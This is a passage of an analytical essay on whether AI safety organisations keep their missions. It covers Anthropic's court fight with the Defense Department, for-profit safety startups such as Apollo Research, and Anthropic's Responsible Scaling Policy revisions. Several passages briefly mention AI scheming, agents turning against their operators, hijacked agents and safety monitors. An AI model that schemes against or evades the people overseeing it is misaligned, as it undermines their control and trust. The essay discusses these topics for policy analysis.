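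Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept 19.9 percent of it. Directors from Ben & Jerry's independent board have challenged Magnum's plans to appoint new directors, according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The brand's charitable foundation won permission to join the case after Magnum stopped funding the foundation. Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its board changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts, but not all, of the lawsuit against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

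A second owner still claims to be keeping the promise after 26 years, far longer than DeepMind's appears to have lasted. It probably lasted because the agreement made the promise to people who could sue. Even so, the owner controls the budget, and each lawsuit has taken months or years. "Social mission" is also broad enough for both sides to say they are honoring it. Founders who want a similar board would do well to give it a fixed budget and a short list of acts it can veto.

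### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows that insisting on customer terms can hurt a company. Anthropic's usage policy for the department banned the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal warfare by autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

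The limits caused little trouble at first. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

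On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

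| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | Section 3252, on risks from "an adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on risks from "any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Practical effect | Blocks this designation and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic | Lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

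In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She had already written in March that the department could "just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She also noted that on March 4, a day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator told Amodei "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

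The appeals court did not think Anthropic's motives mattered. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the majority thought Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

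If a company can't see how the military uses its model, the obvious answer is to train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. Under the majority's ruling, that training can support a finding that the company is a security risk.

The department's concern is reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders shouldn't have to wonder whether their software will work. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

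On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, so contractors that use Claude in work for the department face legal risk until the ruling changes.

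Anthropic told the California court that, by its own estimate, the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The actual loss should be smaller than the estimate because Lin blocked the widest measures. Anthropic could absorb the loss and still raise a record sum when it listed in November. The invented startup, which relied on one customer for most of its income, might have had to close. It couldn't have counted on quick relief from a court either, since the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

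It is less clear what the limits achieved. They kept Anthropic from agreeing to the two uses, but OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Whether the public is safer depends on OpenAI's terms. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

The contract's restrictions bound the department but not Anthropic, which could have dropped them at any time without anyone having a right to sue. A startup that wants its limits to survive this kind of pressure would have to promise them to a third party before a large customer arrives. It could also include an exit clause in the customer's contract, such as six months' notice with full payment, so that a customer who can't accept the limits has an easier option than fighting them.

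## The case for selling products whose buyers pay for safety

Trustees, attorneys general and nonprofits with a right to sue can hold a company to a promise, but they have to notice a breach and then confront people who want to continue it. Some founders hope to rely less on this enforcement by choosing a business whose customers pay for safety. When such a company needs money, it will try to produce more safety, so changing its business to raise revenue will also serve its mission.

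The hypothetical testing startup drifted because training environments paid four times as much as safety tests. If the prices had been reversed, the founders would probably have kept testing without any lock.

A commenter under *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* described the ideal as a startup that would be worth billions "if and only if AI safety was solved", but thought a real startup's value was only loosely tied to its effect on safety. One suggestion in the thread was to sell an outsider an option to buy the company for a billion dollars, so that the founders would gain nothing from making it worth more than that. This might restrain a very successful company, but a startup with fifteen months of cash is worth far less than a billion dollars and would still be tempted by whatever work paid best.

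### Five tests for a safety product

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. When Apollo turned from a nonprofit into a company in January 2026, Hobbhahn (2026) explained in *The case for AGI safety products* which safety work he thought could support a business. He was writing about safety for AI systems that can do safety research themselves, including projects that would take an expert six months or more.

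He set five requirements. The table applies them to the invented startup's old and new businesses.

| Hobbhahn's test | Selling safety tests | Renting out training environments |
|---|---|---|
| It speeds up safety work in particular | Probably | Probably not, since the customer wants more capable agents |
| There is a clear reason to expect it to help with much more advanced AI | Yes, if the startup can update the tests as agents improve | Only if the training teaches safe behavior |
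| It makes the use of advanced agents safer | Yes, if developers act on the results | Only if the training teaches safe behavior |
| Improving it for customers also improves safety | Uncertain, because some customers may prefer tests they can pass | Mostly no |
| It makes a profit | No, it loses $200,000 a month | It brings the company to break-even |

The old business fails the profit test, and the new one fails nearly all the others. This is common enough among safety startups that the tests are worth applying before the first financing round, when founders can still choose a different product or legal form.

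Hobbhahn gives most weight to whether the market rewards work that improves safety. If it doesn't, he thinks selling products is harmful, because the new incentives pull an organization away from its most useful work. He thinks the incentives match safety closely enough in at least some fields, and suggests testing, monitoring, computer security, attacking models to find their flaws, and building tools for understanding how models work inside.

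His argument depends on safety work carrying over in two ways. Work on today's systems must apply to much more capable ones, which he expects because he thinks future systems will be scaled-up versions of current designs. Work on common customer problems must also help with the rarer problems that could cause a catastrophe. For example, file access controls protect a company from dishonest staff and would also limit an AI agent that had turned against its operators.

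He accepts that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on a theoretical breakthrough should reject the idea. He also excludes theoretical research and most work on AI governance, where he thinks pressure from customers would do harm. Monitoring is his best candidate because he expects so many businesses to want it, but he admitted that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

### Why not stay a charity?

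The usual argument is that customers give better feedback than donors. In *Don't default to nonprofit*, a post from the funding platform Manifund, Carol points out that donors typically reconsider a project every three to twelve months, while customers can show what they think within days. Carol also expects any organization to drift toward whatever its funding rewards, so founders should ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay.

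Manifund is itself a nonprofit, and covers most of its costs with a 5 percent fee on donations made through its platform. If users stop finding it helpful, it will close. This slightly weakens the case for becoming a company, because a nonprofit can also depend on satisfying paying users, without investors who push it to grow fast and be sold.

Advocates of safety startups also argue that products spread more easily than research. A hospital executive who would never read a paper on controlling AI agents can still approve the purchase of a safeguard. Once a safeguard is on sale, a government can require hospitals to use it. Advocates also say that a request to an AI system often passes through several companies' software before it has any effect, and each of those companies could buy its own safety check even if the model's developer does nothing.

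Hobbhahn also expected that by 2026 or 2027 it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research. Few donors could pay that much, and he guessed that venture investors would usually decide faster than donors.

But donations may soon grow. A grantmaker at Longview, which advises large donors, replied to Carol that the near future could be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit. Anthropic's founders alone have pledged shares that would be worth roughly $80 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety, or how soon, and Carol doubted that more money would make grantmakers quicker or less cautious. Still, founders who choose a company over a nonprofit only because grants are scarce may find that grants soon become easier to get.

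Supporters often compare AI safety with cybersecurity. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, put that industry at $300 billion, and Hobbhahn noted that security accounts for about 5 to 10 percent of IT spending. The comparison suggests that companies will pay for AI safety, but that they may start too late. Many companies take security seriously only after someone has broken in, and Hobbhahn argues that the worst AI risks need attention before anything has gone wrong.

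### What buyers leave out

Kat Woods makes the plainest objection in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*: "Your customers usually don't care about their purchases making the world better." She says they want their own lives to improve right away. She thinks donors also distort a nonprofit's work, but only slightly, because they usually want to improve the world too. She advises founders to try a nonprofit first and consider a company if the few funders who could support them have refused.

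Carol concedes part of this. A company gets paid only for benefits it can withhold from people who don't pay, and it can't withhold protection against a catastrophe.

Suppose a hospital loses $2 million a year because its AI agents damage patient records. Each year there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will hijack the agents for an attack that does $1 billion of damage, nearly all of it to other people. The expected damage from the attack is $1 million a year, but if the hospital would bear only a fiftieth of it, preventing the attack is worth just $20,000 a year to it. A company selling to this hospital will put almost all its engineers on the records problem. If the same monitor also catches hijackers, the hospital's spending incidentally protects the public, but the company will probably delay any work needed only to catch hijackers.

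An exchange under Woods's post concerned the same point. A commenter with long experience of nonprofits argued that even an excellent test of AI agents achieves nothing if no developer adopts it, and that most new nonprofits achieve nothing for similar reasons. The reply was that sales are evidence that a test solves a customer's immediate problem, but not that it reduces the risk of catastrophe. It added that a failed nonprofit at least does no harm, whereas a typical AI company may slightly raise the risk. Neither side had data. The commenter seems right about tools that work only if developers use them, but no customer can confirm today that a monitor will still work on a much more capable model.

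Hobbhahn acknowledges that his own idea could fail, and calls the main danger "getting pulled sideways". In one of his examples, which closely resembles the invented startup's story, a company sells safety tests to AI developers, who turn out to pay more for tests of ability and for training environments. In another, a company builds safety monitors that customers would rather use to study what a model can do. In a third, AI developers are too small a market, so the company moves to ordinary businesses without a clear reason to think the work will carry over.

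He also worries that people in his position will fool themselves, because every such step comes with an argument that it will help safety later. Training environments would help the company grow and so enlarge its safety budget, and by building monitors for ordinary faults it would learn to build better monitors in general. Both arguments could be right, but the founders have to judge them while short of money. Hobbhahn had made this point more than two years earlier, in a comment on *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023). He added that such choices are hard to undo, since some investors will have joined only for the product and some employees will only want to ship it.

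One commenter under Hobbhahn's post argued that a safety founder could build whatever sells and return to safety work a year later with more money and a bigger team, since most successful startups pivot at least once. The invented founders could have made the same argument for their training contract. The plan works only if the same people still control the company a year later and still want to return to safety work.

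Another commenter, who was thinking of building safety monitors, suggested asking whether an AI company with no interest in safety would have built the same thing. Monitors may mainly make AI agents reliable enough to sell. Apollo's side replied that its monitors might well make businesses more productive but were very unlikely to speed up the most advanced AI research, where hundreds of people already work full-time. That is a reasonable answer about research speed, but it doesn't address the commenter's further worry that reliable agents make building new models more profitable and so attract more investment.

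Ralston invests in safety companies through his Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), so he has a financial reason to promote the market. Yet he wrote that purely profit-driven solutions were unlikely to work against existential threats from misaligned systems, lasting authoritarian surveillance and the loss of a shared sense of reality. If even an investor in the field thinks so, paying customers can't be the main protection against the dangers that many safety companies exist to prevent.

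Hobbhahn's own remedy for the sideways pull is to have founders who care about the mission. That is sensible, but it means the product alone doesn't hold the company to its mission. Customers can keep a company doing the safety work they want for themselves. Any other safety work still depends on who controls the company and what they want.

### A bad track record, or too few cases

A commenter on one essay in favor of safety startups wrote that these companies had a "very bad track record" of keeping to their principles and almost inevitably ended up making things worse. The essay's author replied that he didn't know of enough examples to call it a pattern. He accepted that Anthropic, the best-known case, now speeds up AI development, but pointed out that it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

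In the thread about "net positive" startups, a commenter made a similar claim, that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good. When questioned, the commenter narrowed this to companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, and added that more specialized AI companies with almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably good for the world. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is based on a handful of giant companies and is weak evidence about a firm that sells monitoring tools.

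Small companies have left a thinner record. The table covers seven of them, counting a sale as a pivot.

| Company | Founding aim | Main changes | Legal form or owner | What bound it | Safety work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test AI models for scheming | Nonprofit to company in 2026; added monitoring products | PBC | PBC duties; one independent "mission director" | Research on scheming, tests for AI developers, monitoring |
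| Luthien | AI safety research | Nonprofit to company in 2026 | PBC | PBC duties; founders' pledges and extra votes | Planned products for the coding-agent market |
| Elicit | Use AI to improve human reasoning | Left its nonprofit parent, Ought, in 2023 | PBC | PBC duties | A general research tool, with a disputed effect on safety |
| Goodfire | Understand how AI models work inside | Very fast growth on venture money | PBC | PBC duties | Tools for inspecting models |
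| Conjecture | Research on controlling advanced AI | Turned in 2023 to AI designed to reason in ways people can follow | Private company | No public lock known | Disputed |
| Robust Intelligence | Find flaws in AI models before use | Cisco bought it in 2024 | Part of Cisco | No public lock known | AI security, sold by Cisco |
| Lakera | Protect AI software from manipulation | Check Point bought it in 2025 | Part of Check Point | No public lock known | AI security, sold by Check Point |

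The table can't settle the argument. It omits companies that ran out of money, because they rarely leave a public account of what happened to their mission. The details for Apollo and Luthien come mostly from the companies themselves, and both changed form less than a year ago. The table also has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether these teams would have done more for safety as nonprofits. None of the seven has announced that it has abandoned safety, but a company can do so without announcing it, as the invented startup did.

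The two companies that larger firms bought offer some support for the market view, because the new owners still sell their kind of work. But that work protects businesses from attacks and faulty software, which is the kind of safety buyers most clearly want for themselves. Its continued sales are poor evidence that customers will also pay to prevent a catastrophe.

Goodfire will be a better test. Its co-founder Eric Ho left a recruiting company because he feared an AI catastrophe, and wrote the 2023 post about for-profit safety companies before starting Goodfire. According to Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, investors valued Goodfire at $200 million in April 2025 and $1.25 billion in February 2026. An investor who bought at the later price and wants ten times their money back needs the company to be worth at least $12.5 billion. Selling inspection tools to a few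 AI developers may not bring in enough revenue to support that valuation, which would expose Goodfire to the third of Hobbhahn's sideways pulls.

PBC status, the most common lock in the table, seems to put off few early investors. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, commented on Hobbhahn's post that no investor had cared about PBC status in the company's first financing round, and believed the same was true of a startup called Theorem Labs. These are only two companies, but they are much closer in size to a typical safety startup than Anthropic is.

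### Apollo Research after ten months as a company

Apollo began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and legal duties for a younger project. It was still asking for donations in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (Apollo Research, 2024). On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) because a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its research and tests. It had publicly mentioned the possibility since 2023, so its donors had fair warning.

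The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a value set by an outside firm. This was cleaner than OpenAI's transfer in 2019, although a licence would have given the nonprofit some say over how the company uses the work, which a sale doesn't. Apollo hadn't decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but said that any remaining funds would go to its mission.

Apollo also reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who risked most of his family's wealth in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Few directors have given better evidence that they will speak up at personal risk. But he has only one vote of three, and mission directors would still hold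 only a third of the votes on a board of six. Apollo's announcement left out who can remove them, which may matter more than their mandate.

Since then, Apollo Research's safety work appears to have grown. In May it reported that it had opened a San Francisco office and was hiring for research on scheming as well as for monitoring. In September it argued that outside testers need the same access as employees, because the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to test. On November 16 it described a pilot of this approach at OpenAI, in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, testing and internal use. Apollo would be unlikely to choose that work if it had dropped its mission for easy sales.

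One reason for caution is that Apollo hopes to sell monitoring to some of the same kinds of companies it evaluates, so a harsh report could cost it revenue. Another is that it plans to start with companies at the frontier and then adapt its tools for a broader market. This is nearly the path Hobbhahn warned of in 2023, in which a testing group starts with the most advanced models and gradually shifts toward less important customers who pay more. He would probably answer that lessons from ordinary customers now apply at the frontier. He may be right, but he warned founders to distrust this kind of argument.

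Apollo's mission appears to have survived the pivot, but the market is only part of the reason, because donors still pay for some of its research and governance.

### Luthien's pledges and its empty seat

Luthien made the same change at an earlier stage and gave unusually practical reasons. It had a place in Seldon Lab, a startup program that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profits. Grants moved more slowly than the market for AI coding agents, and the IRS had not yet decided whether donations to Luthien would be tax-deductible.

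Hobbhahn had suggested that funders pay for a six-month trial. Founders would then choose between a company and a nonprofit, and the money would become an investment or a donation. He named Seldon Lab as one of a few programs that come close to this. Luthien, though, had to become a for-profit before it could take part.

Luthien contacted each donor and dealt with their money case by case. Its founders assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so the nonprofit had nothing to sell or license. That was simple and presumably cheap, but it left the nonprofit with no leverage over the company.

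Both of Luthien's founders signed pledges to the mission, and each of their shares carries seven votes. If no other shares carry extra votes, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. In the earlier dilution example, founders with ordinary shares lose their majority in the fourth round, while Luthien's founders would keep theirs through the ninth.

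These extra votes protect the mission from investors but not from the founders. The certificate of incorporation also allows an outside "Mission Guardian" to elect one director, a design that Luthien compared to Anthropic's trust. Luthien has put off filling the seat and has set no deadline. Waiting is understandable at a very small company, but the seat is the only one of these protections that someone other than the founders would control.

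### Epoch's staff and Mechanize

In April 2025 three employees left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, to start Mechanize, a company with the stated goal of automating all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that one of the three, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* described fears that the launch would damage Epoch's reputation, and quoted an Epoch director's sarcastic thanks for a "comms crisis" on his birthday.

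Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and grading systems for AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The invented startup ended up selling something similar. Critics were upset that three of Epoch's staff, who had learned to measure AI's abilities at an organization that many people in AI safety trusted and some had funded, would now use similar skills to increase those abilities.

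It is hard to say what promise anyone broke. Mechanize never claimed to be a safety company. One critic admitted that they had believed Epoch existed to reduce catastrophic risk, and had learned that week that Epoch had openly said otherwise. Epoch also continued its own research. If drift means a gap between what an organization does and how outsiders see it, Epoch had drifted without changing anything.

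The critics still had a point about donors. A grant to a research group also helps train its staff, who can take what they learn anywhere. No lock on Epoch would have prevented this, because a certificate, a trust or a charitable purpose binds the organization and not the people who leave it. Donors who care where the skills go would have to ask before giving, and even then could get little more than a statement of intent.

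By August 2026 the skills were so valuable that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a company of about 35 people (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). That is more than $40 million per person, though the price also covers technology. Earlier in the year Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million (Infobae, 2026, *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize*). A safety company that knows how to build realistic tests for agents could be tempted by a similar offer. But Goodfire's reported valuation suggests that investors will pay comparable sums for a company that sells safety products, in its case tools for understanding models.

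The form of the proposed deal also matters to safety companies. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively, though the terms could still change. Infobae reports that Google made similar deals with Character AI in 2024 and the coding startup Windsurf in 2025, and that some companies prefer them because they attract less antitrust scrutiny than a full purchase. If a safety startup made such a deal, its shares might never change hands, so a veto over a sale or a promise required of any buyer might never apply. The company would keep its mission director and public benefit, but the people who could carry out the mission would be working for Google.

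## The case for keeping safety commitments open to revision

Most of the locks described so far require someone to guess what the company will face, and AI has changed faster than most people guessed. For example, a founder who set up a veto over any sale of her company probably didn't imagine a buyer who would hire the staff and license the code instead. Some people who work on safety therefore conclude that a company should keep its safety commitments easy to change.

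Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best test of that view. It sets out the safeguards Anthropic wants in place before it trains or releases more capable models. From 2023 it included a promise to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped most of that promise in February 2026 and explained why at length.

### How a locked promise can do harm

Suppose a nonprofit could enforce the hypothetical startup's promise to publish every safety test. In one test, a customer's agent discovers a previously unknown flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use. Publishing the result immediately would help attackers, which the founders never intended. Withholding it would break the promise unless the nonprofit agreed to an exception in time.

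A rule can also pull effort away from better uses. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, gives an example. The old policy pushed staff to protect the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and they concentrated on limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic underinvested in duller security work that would have helped against many more threats.

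His most original argument is that strict commitments can discourage honest risk assessment. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not crossed them. He believes Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, although he isn't a neutral judge. The same problem could affect any constraint that depends on a company's assessment of itself, because a harsher penalty gives the assessors a stronger reason to find nothing wrong.

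The most common argument is that a company that stops alone leaves AI development to less careful rivals. Whether that raises the overall risk depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 3 percent chance, for a total of about 4 percent. If the careful developer stops, it removes its own risk, but its customers and staff may move to the careless one, which then grows faster. The pause still lowers the total if the careless developer's risk rises to 3.5 percent, but raises it if that risk reaches 4.5 percent. Anthropic argued that a pause could increase the overall risk in this way, but gave no figures.

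The argument is much weaker for a small startup. If the twelve-person testing company had refused to rent out its simulated offices, the customer might have gone elsewhere, but no careless rival would have gained control of the most advanced AI.

### From a pause to a plan

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter security and checks than the one below. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the next level.

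Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this system on February 24, 2026.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| If rivals' models are dangerous | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency such as a reckless rogue state | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
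| Plans for future safeguards | Define each new level before training models at the level below it | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Changing the policy | Board approval after consulting the trust | The same |

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, which is nearly right. Two promises to delay remain, but they apply only to models that could dramatically speed up research, which the policy calls "highly capable". The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has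 a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

If Anthropic is slightly ahead of one careless rival, the first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because the rival's safeguards are weak. Version 3.0 therefore contains no promise to delay in the kind of race that worries people most.

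The Roadmap is meant to maintain the pressure that the pause once put on staff. Its goals include comprehensive records of important AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behavior, and a method of attacking Anthropic's safeguards that finds more flaws than its outside bug hunters do. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly and try not to lower goals merely because it can't reach them. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

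In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes how dangerous its models are, what it has done to reduce the danger, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. An outside reviewer must comment publicly only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. He is probably right about the incentive, but a bad finding may now lead to no action.

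Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records four more amendments by July 8. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations other than the two listed, and let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring that at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September, according to Mowshowitz, so the minimum is now fewer than one in 25. The company's growth is a fair reason to restrict secrets, but fewer employees can now check whether the public version leaves out something important.

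### Whether Anthropic could have seen the cost coming

Critics reply that a promise was never a commitment if the company revises it when keeping it starts to require sacrifices. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accused Anthropic of dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

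Anthropic presented the pause as a commitment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that the pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The last version before the rewrite, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still began by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Outsiders also read it as a commitment, including GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* called the pledge a big part of the company's pitch to customers. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

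The difficulty was also foreseeable. In 2023 Anthropic expected its ASL-3 promises to be "difficult, binding constraints" and undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies wouldn't make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. Version 3.0 allows a form of the argument that Anthropic rejected there. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of these policies, admits that even then he thought one likely requirement, protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, was out of reach if powerful AI came soon. He hoped people would eventually "figure something out".

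In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high, and newer models had arrived by the time such studies ended.

This uncertainty is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a poor reason to drop the pause. When Anthropic was unsure in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and found the burden reasonable. Uncertainty became a serious problem only because the next levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, though Karnofsky doesn't think the lack of regulation was a recent discovery. An executive told TIME, in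 a remark Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

So new knowledge explains much of the rewrite, but competition and cost explain the loss of the pause. A smaller change also fits the critics' account. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users. That may be true, but people are likely to be suspicious when a company eases a standard just as it has to meet it.

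It was probably a coincidence that version 3.0 came out on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and Anthropic refused to give up the two military limits that Hegseth wanted removed. Some critics suspected pressure from the Pentagon, and CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) also noted the timing.

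Still, "never a commitment" goes too far, because the policy evidently changed what Anthropic did while its requirements were hard but possible to meet. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the RSP, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. Anthropic could also have kept the pause in the policy and defined the next level so loosely that its models always passed. Announcing the change before breaking the promise was more honest, though it didn't help anyone who had relied on it.

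### Amodei's promise on listing day

When Anthropic listed its shares, nearly nine months after version 3.0, Dario Amodei made a promise much like the one the company had given up. In a message quoted by Hindustan Times, he said Anthropic would control how fast it trains and releases its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that it wouldn't give in to business or political pressure, and he attached no condition about rivals.

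Anthropic committed to less in its S-1 registration statement. By Mowshowitz's reading, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but the rest of its plan for "pacing the frontier" has to apply across the industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to build better AI. Amodei's position and the S-1's may be compatible, if he meant taking time over each model and the S-1 was about slowing the whole field. But in February Anthropic stopped promising to hold back an unsafe model regardless of what its rivals do.

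No outsider appears to have the right to enforce Amodei's statement. The RSP is voluntary, and its July version says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in most situations. Stockholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests, but the safe harbor protects almost any informed decision. A buyer of shares might claim that the statement misled investors, but would have to show that Amodei didn't mean it and that the failure to pause lowered the share price.

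California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, comes closest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet such laws, so the rule may not cover a promise in a listing-day message. The fine is also tiny for Anthropic, which earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

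Anthropic could afford to keep the promise for a while. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and received about $79 billion more from the listing. It would also keep earning money from existing models during a pause. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company can't cancel most of its large cloud contracts. In a long pause, it would have to pay for a great deal of computing power that it had decided not to use for training.

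The statement therefore depends on the people who already control Anthropic, mainly its directors and founders. It may still be useful to them, because a director who wants to delay a release can now quote the chief executive.

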